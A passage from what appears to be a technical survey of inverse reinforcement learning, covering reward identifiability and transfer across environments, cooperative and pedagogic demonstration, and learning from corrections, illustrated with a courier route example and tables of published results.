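Several of the earlier rules for selecting a reward also lead to D. The largest margin gives $t = 0$ and the average of the feasible set gives $t = 1/6$, both below $1/4$. They agree because each rule favours low values of $t$, not because the courier's trips support a low value. The centroid from *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* ignores minutes and mud, so it can't rank the remaining routes.

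A Boltzmann model always gives an answer, but the answer depends on $\beta$. For the earlier courier who takes A nine times for every B, $\beta(2 - 6t) = \ln 9$, so the fitted $t$ passes $1/4$ when $\beta$ passes $2\ln 9$, or about 4.4. Below that value the learner takes D, and above it the learner takes B. A high $\beta$ means the courier rarely chooses a much worse route, so even a few trips on B suggest that B is nearly as good as A. As before, the recordings provide little information about $\beta$.

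Feature matching does worse here than always taking D. The learner can no longer average 10 minutes and no mud, so it picks the mixture of routes that comes closest. This puts a weight of $12/13$ on D and $1/13$ on C, even though C is both slower and muddier than D. D is a minute quicker than the courier's old route, so a few long trips on C bring the average time closer to 10 minutes. If the courier was optimal, the mixture's cost per trip is between 0.15 and 0.18 higher than D's. Syed and Schapire's learner, which assumes that delay and mud are both bad, would always take D. It guarantees only that D's cost is at most 1 higher than that of the courier's trips on A.

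### Why equivalent rewards come apart

In problems with several steps, potential shaping causes further disagreement. Shaping changes the reward without changing the optimal policy, but the cancellation that makes this work depends on the dynamics. Suppose the learner infers a shaped reward in an environment with dynamics $p$:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

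If it then plans in an environment with dynamics $p'$, the part of the shaping that fits the new dynamics still cancels. What remains is

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \big[p(s'|s,a) - p'(s'|s,a)\big]\,\Phi(s')$$

In the earlier bridge example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, riding onto the bridge earned an extra 9, and the later penalty of 10 for leaving it cancelled this. Now suppose a barrier turns cyclists back at the entrance. The inferred reward still gives 9 for riding towards the bridge, but the learner never gets onto the bridge, so it never incurs the penalty. If it rides at the barrier forever, it collects $9/(1-0.9) = 90$ in discounted reward. Watching the courier on the open bridge could not have ruled this reward out.

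The problem is that the reward is attached to the action. If the bonus depended on where the action actually led, it would cancel along every path under any dynamics, and riding at the barrier would earn nothing.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out an extreme case. Under the maximum causal entropy model with $\beta = 1$, the logarithm of the expert's policy, $\ln \pi_E(a|s)$, is itself a reward that fits the expert's behavior. It scores each action by how good it was for the expert, including its later consequences. This reward works perfectly in the expert's environment, but elsewhere it mostly rewards the learner for repeating the expert's actions, even if they now lead somewhere useless.

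### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues avoid this by restricting the learned reward to depend only on the state. Suppose the true reward $r(s)$ also has this form, and the learner finds another reward $r(s) + b(s)$ that fits the same Boltzmann-rational expert. The difference must then be shaping, so for some function $f$,

$$b(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,f(s') - f(s)$$

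for every action $a$. The left side is the same for all actions, so every action available in $s$ must lead to the same average value of $f$. If the courier can ride from a junction either to the bridge or to the market, $f$ must be equal at the bridge and the market. When enough of these comparisons link all the states together, $f$ is the same everywhere. The learned reward then differs from the true one only by a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy under any dynamics.

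This argument needs a Boltzmann-rational expert, because it uses the sizes of the differences between actions, which an exactly optimal expert doesn't reveal.

The method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two neural networks together. One, $g(s)$, stands for the reward and the other, $h(s)$, for the shaping. They combine into a score for each move:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

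The learner then repeats these steps:

1. It acts in the expert's environment with its current policy $\pi$ and records what happens.
2. It trains $g$ and $h$ to tell the expert's moves from its own, where the predicted probability that a move is the expert's is $e^f/(e^f + \pi(a|s))$.
3. It improves its policy by reinforcement learning, with $f - \ln \pi(a|s)$ as the reward.

When the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, training to the optimum makes $g$ equal to the true reward and $h$ equal to the value of each state, both up to a constant. The learner then discards $h$ and uses $g$ to plan in the new environment.

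In small simulated MDPs, Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward. In continuous control tasks whose dynamics changed after training, the state-only rewards led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. When the environment stayed the same, AIRL did about as well as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method for copying behaviour.

The restriction is harmful if the expert's true reward depends on actions. Suppose the courier avoids hills because pedalling up them is tiring. A reward that depends only on the state would penalize being on a hill, so an electric delivery robot using that reward would take long, needless detours.

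Fu and colleagues also require every pair of states to be connected through a chain in which neighbouring states can follow the same earlier state. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this isn't always enough when the dynamics are random. Suppose every ferry from an island lands at the north or the south pier with equal probability. The piers are connected because both can follow the island, but the courier's choice of ferry can't reveal which pier it prefers. If a new timetable sends one ferry only to the north pier, the learner won't know whether to take it.

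*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the original condition too restrictive and hard to verify. It instead requires the rank of $P - I$ (the number of linearly independent rows) to be one less than the number of states, where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states. The paper argues that this holds naturally when there are many states. But $P$ doesn't record whether different actions lead to different places, so a town with these ferries can also meet the condition. Ruling that case out requires a further assumption about the actions.

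### Watching the expert in more than one environment

The learner can also narrow down the reward by watching the expert in a different environment. Seeing the courier choose between B and D would be enough to decide between them, but an indirect comparison can also work. Suppose that before the flood, roadworks lengthened route A to 12 minutes, and the courier could choose only between A, B and C. A then took six minutes longer than B but had two fewer units of mud. If an optimal courier still took A, avoiding a unit of mud is worth at least three minutes, so $t$ is at most $1/4$ and D is at least as good as B. If the courier switched to B, then B is at least as good as D.

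If the courier is only within 0.5 of optimal, the same choice of the longer A shows only that $t \le 5/16$, and the learner could still lose 0.25 by taking D.

For Boltzmann-rational experts, the comparison leads to a general test. Each expert's policy determines the reward except for the unknown state values. If two experts share a reward and a known $\beta$ but act in different environments, then for every state and action

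$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi_1(a|s) + V_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s'|s,a)V_1(s') = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi_2(a|s) + V_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s'|s,a)V_2(s')$$

With $S$ states, the learner has $2S$ unknown values and one linear equation for each state and action. The condition that Cao and colleagues gave for recovering the reward up to a constant is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as

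$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_A} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_A} \end{pmatrix} = 2S - 1$$

where $P^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The rank can't reach $2S$, because adding a constant to the reward never changes the expert's behaviour. They prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

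In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as the condition requires. The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares when the two environments differed only in how often moves went astray (40% of the time in one and 20% in the other), and on the same grid when only the expert's discount factor changed.

Rolland and colleagues prove that when part of the state is beyond the experts' control, the reward can't be fully identified, however many experts are observed. For example, a courier can't change the weather, so an extra reward for rain would not affect any of the courier's choices, and nobody could detect it. For the same reason, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner can't change the weather either.

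They therefore also give a weaker condition for transfer to one particular new environment. Every reward that fits the existing experts leads to the right policy there if and only if watching another expert in that environment would not rule out any of these rewards. In a windy grid with 400 states, four experts, each facing a different mixture of wind directions, were enough for the learner to act optimally under other mixtures without fully identifying the reward.

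A model of a firm's investment decisions gave a similar result. The firm controls its capital but not random changes in its productivity. Observing firms under two levels of volatility gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The learner could still predict behaviour at a third volatility level more than ten times as high. When it also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of three features, including output and investment, it could identify the reward exactly. The two features in the courier example, minutes and mud, help in the same way because they leave only one unknown number.

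### How different the environments must be

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. In the earlier town with a west and an east side, suppose crossing the river always succeeds in one environment and fails once in a million attempts in the other. The rank is then 3, as required, but the two experts behave almost identically, so the learner would need an enormous number of trips to benefit from the difference.

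*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which a pair of environments passes the rank test, yet the exact opposite of the true reward also fits the experts' behavior well. There are two states, and the experts want to be in the second. In one environment, the agent lands in the first state 75% of the time whatever it does. In the other, it lands there 25% of the time, except that one action in the first state makes this slightly more likely. The opposite reward fits well because the experts have almost no influence over where they end up.

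Once actions matter, the mistake greatly reduces the learner's return. In the new environment, an agent in the first state always moves to the second, where it can choose to stay or go back. With a reward of 1 per step in the second state and $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy without an entropy bonus earns an average discounted return of 9.5. A learner that plans for the opposite reward leaves the second state whenever it can and earns an average of 5.

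Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass-or-fail test with an angle. In each environment, the reward changes that the learner can't detect form a flat space, like a line or a plane. The spaces for two environments always share the constant changes. The rank condition says that they share nothing else, while the angle $\theta$ between the remaining parts measures how close they come to overlapping. If each expert has a gap of at most $\hat\varepsilon$ under the inferred reward, then the learner's regret in any new environment is at most

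$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus, the allowed rewards and the environment. Reducing the angle from 60 to 6 degrees makes the bound about 91 times larger. The gaps and the regret here include the entropy bonus.

They also prove a bound for a learner that has seen only one expert:

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big\}$$

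Here $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between the expert's environment and the new one, and $D$ is the greatest distance between two allowed rewards. More demonstrations can reduce $\hat\varepsilon$ but not the second term, which is small only if the new environment resembles the expert's. For example, a reward inferred on dry roads may work on damp roads but not on ice.

The constants in these bounds are very large. For the usual entropy bonus, four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta = 1$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the two-expert bound is more than a quadrillion times $\hat\varepsilon$. This bound is a worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say the constants may be improvable. They tested the idea on a windy grid, with one expert in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the inferred rewards then transferred better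 both to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged actions.

The bound grows exponentially with $\beta$, so the guarantees are weaker for experts who make fewer mistakes, because such experts rarely show how much worse the second-best action is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain for exactly optimal experts unless the possible rewards are restricted. Their results still hold, with an extra error term, if the experts deviate from the assumed model instead of choosing at random within it.

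### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations are often expensive, and it can be easier to change the environment than to collect more of them. A robotics laboratory, for example, can vary the weight of an object much more easily than it can hire another skilled operator. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the learner choose which environment the expert acts in next.

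Their learner first goes through the available environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how strongly the best policy in each environment depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and asks for the next demonstration where this dependence is greatest. After the first phase, the worst regret across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In other environments, some additional error may remain however much data the learner collects, because some parts of the reward never affected behaviour in the available ones.

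Villin and colleagues tested this on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. The learner had ten environments to choose from and saw 100 demonstrations. In one set of tests all ten environments differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other some were much more alike than others. The table gives the worst regret over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
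|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Robust imitation across environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |

When the environments differ from one another to a similar degree, nearly all of the benefit comes from seeing several of them, and actively choosing among them adds little. Active choice matters more when some environments are nearly redundant, because taking them in turn wastes demonstrations. An inferred reward does not always transfer better than a copied policy. With a single environment, cloning had a lower worst regret than the inferred reward in both sets of tests.

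The difference was larger in a test with 100 mazes. A learner that actively chose mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that a learner taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. The active learner often picked mazes with unreachable goals. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that none of the reachable squares is better than another.

All the simulated experts followed the maximum entropy model, and the learner knew their $\beta$. If the expert departs from the model, the guarantee gains an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality, and choosing better environments doesn't remove it.

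### Learning the reward and the new policy together

Even when the reward is identifiable, the learner has to estimate it from limited data and plan in the new environment. The obvious approach is to estimate the reward first and then plan. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares this with solving both problems at once.

One way to remove the reward ambiguity is to assume that the learner knows the reward of a reference action in each state, such as giving a patient no treatment. This fixes the unknown state values and so determines the rest of the reward. Economists often use assumptions of this kind. A wrong reference reward doesn't change the best policy in the expert's own environment, but it can lead the learner to choose the wrong action in a new one.

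When the learner estimates the reward first, it plans with a reward that includes any error left from the fit. In the joint method, the equations for the two environments constrain each other, and small errors of this kind cancel to a first approximation. Errors in the estimated dynamics of the expert's environment affect both methods.

Hao and colleagues tested both on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The learner had 2,500 expert episodes from the original simulator and 25,000 ordinary episodes from a version with altered dynamics. The temperature in the table says how random the target policy should be, and the value error is the average squared error in the estimated value of each state:

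| Temperature | Value error, separate | Value error, joint | Regret, separate | Regret, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

The joint method estimates values far more accurately, but its policies are only 1 to 4% better. A policy depends on how actions compare within a state, so a large error in the value of the whole state may not change what the learner does. The more accurate estimates would matter more to a hospital that wanted to predict patients' outcomes than to one that only wanted a treatment policy.

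### Combining a familiar goal with familiar dynamics

Sometimes the learner has seen each part of a new situation but never the combination. It may have watched couriers deliver letters on dry roads, letters on ice, and hot food on dry roads, and now has to deliver hot food on ice. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) trains two neural networks for this problem. One summarises what the expert's states have in common under the same dynamics, whatever the goal, and the other what they have in common under the same goal, whatever the dynamics. The reward for a new combination is higher when the learner's state resembles the expert's on both summaries at the same stage of the task.

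On four simulated robots, the resulting policies achieved 93 to 97% of the expert's return on unseen combinations, compared with 89 to 92% for the best competing method on each robot. Using one network instead of two reduced performance on three of the robots to between 27 and 59%, so separating goals from dynamics helped. In simulated tasks such as feeding a person around unfamiliar obstacles, the method succeeded 62% of the time, twice the rate of the best alternative.

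The learner needs a lot of help to do this. The environment labels the dynamics, the goal and the current stage of the task, and the learner also sees some of the states that an expert visits in the new combination. In the main tests it saw 20% of the states from one expert run. Gui and colleagues varied this share on a simulated running robot:

| Share of the expert's states seen | ConTraIRL | Best other method |
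|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The scores are fractions of the expert's return. With no states from the new combination, every method failed almost completely. Someone therefore has to perform the task in the new conditions at least once before the learner can, which is impossible if the learner is needed because no expert can perform the task in those conditions.

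## When the learner is there to help the expert

A robot that watches someone fetch coffee every morning may correctly infer that this person values coffee. If it adopted that reward as its own, or copied the person's behaviour, it would start fetching coffee for itself. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues use this example to explain that a helper's objective should always be for the person to do well, and that it should use what it learns about the person's reward only to achieve that.

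They also point out that ordinary IRL assumes the expert does the task efficiently, which is often a bad way to teach. Someone who makes coffee quickly doesn't show where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot has stood on the hot plate too long. An expert who wants a useful helper later has a reason to demonstrate the task less efficiently now, which conflicts with the assumption of near-optimality.

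### One reward that only the expert knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the situation as a game between a human and a robot, here the expert and the learner. At the start, chance picks a state and a reward parameter $\theta$, and only the expert sees $\theta$. At each step both players see the state and act, and both receive the same reward:

$$R(s, a^E, a^L; \theta)$$

Here $a^E$ is the expert's action and $a^L$ is the learner's. The learner does well only if it learns what the expert wants, and the expert benefits from anything that helps the learner do so. Therefore, neither teaching nor learning needs its own reward.

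Finding the best pair of policies is extremely hard in general when two players have different information. It is much easier in this game because the only private information is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding this pair is equivalent to solving a problem with a single decision-maker who can't see part of the state, and that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the learner's belief about $\theta$. The best pair is still an ideal, because it assumes the players can agree on their policies in advance.

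In the apprenticeship version of the game, the learner watches the expert in a first phase and acts alone in a second. It gets no new information in the second phase, so it should plan for the mean of the rewards it still considers possible, as in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method. If the expert simply does the task well in the first phase, ordinary IRL is the learner's best response, but doing the task well may not be the expert's best response to a learner that uses IRL.

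### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with a small example. The expert values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. The learner initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The expert goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The learner then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

An expert who thinks only of the current step makes two paperclips if $\theta$ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. One of each is optimal only at 0.5. A learner that assumes this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples.

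Suppose $\theta$ is really 0.49. The two items are then worth almost the same, and 50 of each would be better than 90 staples:

| Expert makes | Expert's part | Learner makes | Learner's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The expert gives up 0.02 and gains more than 4. Making one of each yields a total of 51 for any $\theta$, while making two paperclips yields $92\theta$ and making two staples yields $92(1-\theta)$. One of each is therefore best when $\theta$ is between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The learner's responses remain optimal when the expert acts this way, so neither player has a reason to change again.

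Averaged over all values of $\theta$, teaching raises the expected total only slightly, from 69 to 69.27. The total would be 69.28 if the expert could simply tell the learner $\theta$. Teaching therefore recovers nearly all of what is lost when the learner doesn't know $\theta$, but in this example that loss is rarely large.

### Demonstrations on a grid

In a larger test, a simulated expert steered a robot around a grid for half the available time, and the robot then acted alone from a random square. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a particular point. The learner used maximum entropy IRL.

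One expert maximised reward during the demonstration. The other chose a trajectory $\tau$ that maximised

$$\theta \cdot \phi(\tau) - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the trajectory, and $\phi_\theta$ holds the totals that the learner would expect from someone with reward $\theta$. The second term makes the demonstration look typical of the true reward to this particular learner, and $\eta$ says how much that matters. In one example with two areas of high reward, the first expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the learner found out little about the other. The second expert visited both.

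Across 500 random rewards, the learner had lower regret and inferred a reward closer to the true one after the instructive demonstrations. Regret was lowest when the learner assumed a moderate $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ it learns nothing from behaviour, while at a very high $\beta$ many rewards predict the same trajectory, so the expert cannot signal which is right. The test favoured teaching, because the simulated teacher knew exactly how the learner would interpret each trajectory. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests that near-optimal demonstrations may be easier for people to give, since an ideal teacher has to think about the robot's learning as well as the task.

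### How people teach

People change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked 60 people to cross a grid to a goal. White tiles were safe, and each of three other colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. All participants knew which colours were safe. Half just did the task, while the other half knew that someone would watch them and then apply what they had shown to a new grid.

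The people who were teaching walked over more kinds of safe tile and often went back and forth between them. They made an average of 1.38 return visits to squares, compared with 0.10 for the other group. The two groups scored about the same because detours over safe tiles lost them no points.

A standard IRL algorithm recovered the reward more accurately from the teachers, even though it assumes that people are only doing the task. So a learner can benefit from a detour even if it misunderstands why the person made it.

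### Mistaking teaching for doing, and the reverse

The benefit isn't guaranteed. Suppose the courier has $t = 0.28$, so route A costs 2.8 and route B costs 3.12. Route A will soon flood, and a learner will then make five deliveries by either B or the diversion, which takes 9 minutes, crosses 1 unit of mud and costs 3.24. If the learner sees the courier take A and assumes exact optimality, its average estimate is $t = 1/6$, and it will choose the diversion. If the courier takes B instead, its own trip costs 0.32 more, but the learner will choose B and save 0.12 on each of the five deliveries.

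However, the learner now estimates that $t$ is at least $1/3$, with an average of $2/3$. It treats a unit of mud as only as bad as half a minute, when the courier minds it as much as 2.6 minutes. On another trip it might ride through a unit of mud to save one minute, which would leave the courier worse off by 0.44.

The opposite mistake is to assume that someone is teaching when they are only doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, but a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and then sees someone use the pavement. It should put the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds if the person is just walking and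 at 100% if the person is teaching, so wrongly assuming teaching makes it overconfident.

Milli and Dragan prove that this second mistake is never the less costly of the two. Let $E_0$ be an expert who does the task and $L_0$ a learner that assumes so. Let $E_1$ be an expert who teaches $L_0$, and $L_1$ a learner that assumes teaching. If $U$ is their shared payoff, then

$$U(E_1,L_1) \ge U(E_1,L_0) \ge U(E_0,L_0) \ge U(E_0,L_1)$$

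The first and last inequalities hold because each learner responds as well as possible to the behaviour it assumes. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with $L_0$ as a demonstrator who ignores it.

They then tested both learners on the data from the coloured tiles. The learner that assumed people were just doing the task was more accurate even when people were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that 30% of the people asked to teach behaved more like people doing the task. But in simulations with this mixture, the learner that assumed people were teaching only dropped to 90% accuracy, still better than the other learner. Real teachers must therefore differ from the model in other ways too.

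Giving the learner a mixed model that predicted people's actions much better did not improve its inferences about the reward. A model can predict better overall by improving on actions that already reveal the reward, even if it gets worse at predicting ambiguous ones.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the assumption of teaching. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and each will add one more. The first possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. A person who wants the second shape can place either block first. If the robot assumes that the person ignores it and starts with a belief $b$ in the first shape, then seeing a block at the side can raise that belief only to

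$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

even if the person never makes mistakes. When $b$ is below $1/3$, the result is below one half, so the robot builds the second shape whatever the person does. A robot that expects signals treats a block at the side as a request for the first shape and a block on top as a request for the second. The signal is free, because someone who wants the second shape loses nothing by starting at the top.

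If the person doesn't know about the signal, the result can be worse than before. Suppose people want the second shape 80% of the time and the robot knows this. The chance of building the right shape is then:

| Robot assumes | Person signals | Person only does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 100% | 60% |
| Task performance | 80% | 80% |

These numbers follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac care more about control than about the average. A person who wants the first shape can never get it from the robot that assumes task performance, while anyone who learns the signal can get either shape from the other robot.

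People seem to judge case by case whether an action is a signal. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, found that people tend to see a movement as communicative if it makes little sense as an attempt to change the world, especially if it is repetitive. Going back and forth over safe tiles fits that description.

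A demonstrator can also indicate a goal with a gesture, without performing any of the task. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a system trained on labelled examples learned pick-and-place tasks from gestures that only reached towards the goal. It scored 0.82 on a measure of closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for reinforcement learning with the true reward. Imitation methods scored zero or less.

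Another option is to train the teachers. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance on how to demonstrate a movement. This improved the robot's learning by 89% on the movement the novices practised and by 70% on new ones.

### Helping people build houses

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied the shared-reward game to building houses in Minecraft, where only the person sees the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then searches for actions that are likely to help.

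To train the assistant, they needed a simulated person. They compared several, including two trained by reinforcement learning to build as well as possible:

| Simulated person | Error in predicting real people working alone | House finished after 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser with some randomness | 12.23 | 79% |
| Reward maximiser with search | 6.85 | 82% |
| Cloned from recordings | 1.89 | 9% |
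| Cloned, with planning added | 1.98 | 26% |
| Real people | – | 25% |

The reward maximisers built far too fast and predicted people badly. The clones predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, apparently because their errors accumulated. Combining cloning with planning gave the best assistants overall.

Human participants rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections: when a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the other wrong ones.

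### Demonstrating only after a surprise

Corrections like these can replace demonstrations given in advance. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that acts for the same person in one task after another. The person's reward in each task is $\theta^* + R$. The learner knows the task reward $R$, such as a reward for parking in a space, but not $\theta^*$, which covers things the person always cares about, such as not boxing in other cars. Each task proceeds as follows:

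1. The learner sees the dynamics and $R$, and proposes a policy.
2. If the policy's suboptimality gap under the person's full reward is at most $\varepsilon$, the person does nothing.
3. Otherwise the learner has surprised the person, who demonstrates an optimal policy.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every $\theta$ it still considers possible, and plans for the one at the centre, $c$. Let $x$ be the feature expectations of its policy and $x^*$ those of the demonstration. After a surprise, the demonstration is better by more than $\varepsilon$ under the true reward, but it isn't better under $c$. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives

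$$(\theta^* - c)\cdot(x^* - x) > \varepsilon$$

The learner can therefore discard the half of the ellipsoid where this product is negative, and draw the smallest new ellipsoid around the rest. Each surprise shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion, but the cuts never remove values very close to $\theta^*$. With $d$ unknown weights between −1 and 1, and suitably scaled features, there can be at most

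$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

surprises. For 10 weights and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 1,065, however many tasks there are and in whatever order they come. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller adds only about 500. Amin and colleagues also prove that some sequences of tasks force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes of order $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

The learner may never identify $\theta^*$ this way, because a series of similar tasks reveals little about it, but such a series also gives the learner few chances to make mistakes. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can identify the reward to within $\varepsilon$ with on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ demonstrations, by running a binary search on all the states at once.

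When the expert demonstrates single trajectories instead of whole policies, the bound grows to order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The expert must also start from the state where the learner went wrong, since a new trajectory from the beginning might never reach that state.

Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, study a similar problem that arises in navigation apps, which recommend a route and then see which one the driver takes. They limit the total regret over $T$ recommendations to order $d\log T$. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, gives efficient methods whose number of mistakes doesn't grow with $T$. This requires that the expert's choice is uniquely optimal every time and that some set of weights makes it better than every alternative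 by a fixed margin.

Amin and colleagues assume optimal demonstrations, but their proof needs only a demonstration that beats the learner's policy by more than $\varepsilon$. An expert with a suboptimality gap of at most $\varepsilon'$ therefore suffices, provided it demonstrates only when the learner's gap exceeds $\varepsilon + \varepsilon'$.

A correction that replaces the learner's choice with a worse one is more harmful. Suppose the learner guesses $t = 0.3$, so it takes route A, and the courier, who always takes B out of habit, corrects it to B. The learner will then discard every value below 0.3, including the true value of 0.25. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) describes the same danger for recommendations.

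Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, have a method that tolerates such choices. If the expert's suboptimality gaps add up to $\Delta_T$ over $T$ rounds, the learner's total regret is at most of order

$$d\ln T + \sqrt{\Delta_T\, d \ln T}$$

The learner's average regret per trip shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, even if the courier loses 0.5 on every trip. But this regret compares the learner's choices with the courier's actual choices, so a learner that takes B every day satisfies the guarantee.

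## Testing the assumption and what a false one costs

A learner can test part of the near-optimality assumption before acting on it. The available tests are good at detecting behaviour that no permitted reward can explain, but poor at detecting an expert who makes the same plausible mistake every time, like the courier who takes B out of habit.

### Whether any permitted reward fits

The quickest check is whether the feasible reward set is empty. For a courier who takes route C every day, the set is empty because C is slower and muddier than A, so no non-negative weights make it the best route. The courier therefore cannot be exactly optimal.

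The designer can then look for the smallest ε at which some permitted reward fits. This is the lowest grade that any permitted reward gets in Lazzati and colleagues' scheme. The two conditions that Kim and colleagues use for a near-optimal expert are linear in ε, the reward and the state values, so a linear program can find this smallest ε by minimising ε subject to those conditions.

For the courier who takes C, the smallest value is $8/3$, at $t = 1/3$. Syed and Schapire's learner also guarantees an improvement of $8/3$ over this courier.

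Even under the most favourable weights, at $t = 1/3$, the courier loses $8/3$, three times the average loss of $8/9$ from picking a route at random. Something in the model is wrong, but the check doesn't show what. The courier may have a friend on route C, or may think that A is closed.

The answer also depends on which rewards the designer permits. If the weights can have either sign and only their overall size is fixed, many rewards make C exactly optimal. Under all of them, the courier likes long trips, mud, or both. If every direction of the weights is equally likely, the courier likes long trips in 93% of the cases where C is optimal. The smallest ε drops from $8/3$ to zero, but only because the learner attributes a bad choice to an unusual preference.

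If the set of permitted rewards includes a constant reward, as Kim and colleagues' set does, the smallest ε is always zero and the check is useless.

If the permitted rewards include the true one, the smallest ε is a lower bound on the expert's true gap, which can be much larger. For example, the courier who takes B out of habit has a smallest ε of zero, since B is optimal for any $t$ of at least $1/3$. But if the true value is $t = 0.25$, the courier loses 0.5 per trip.

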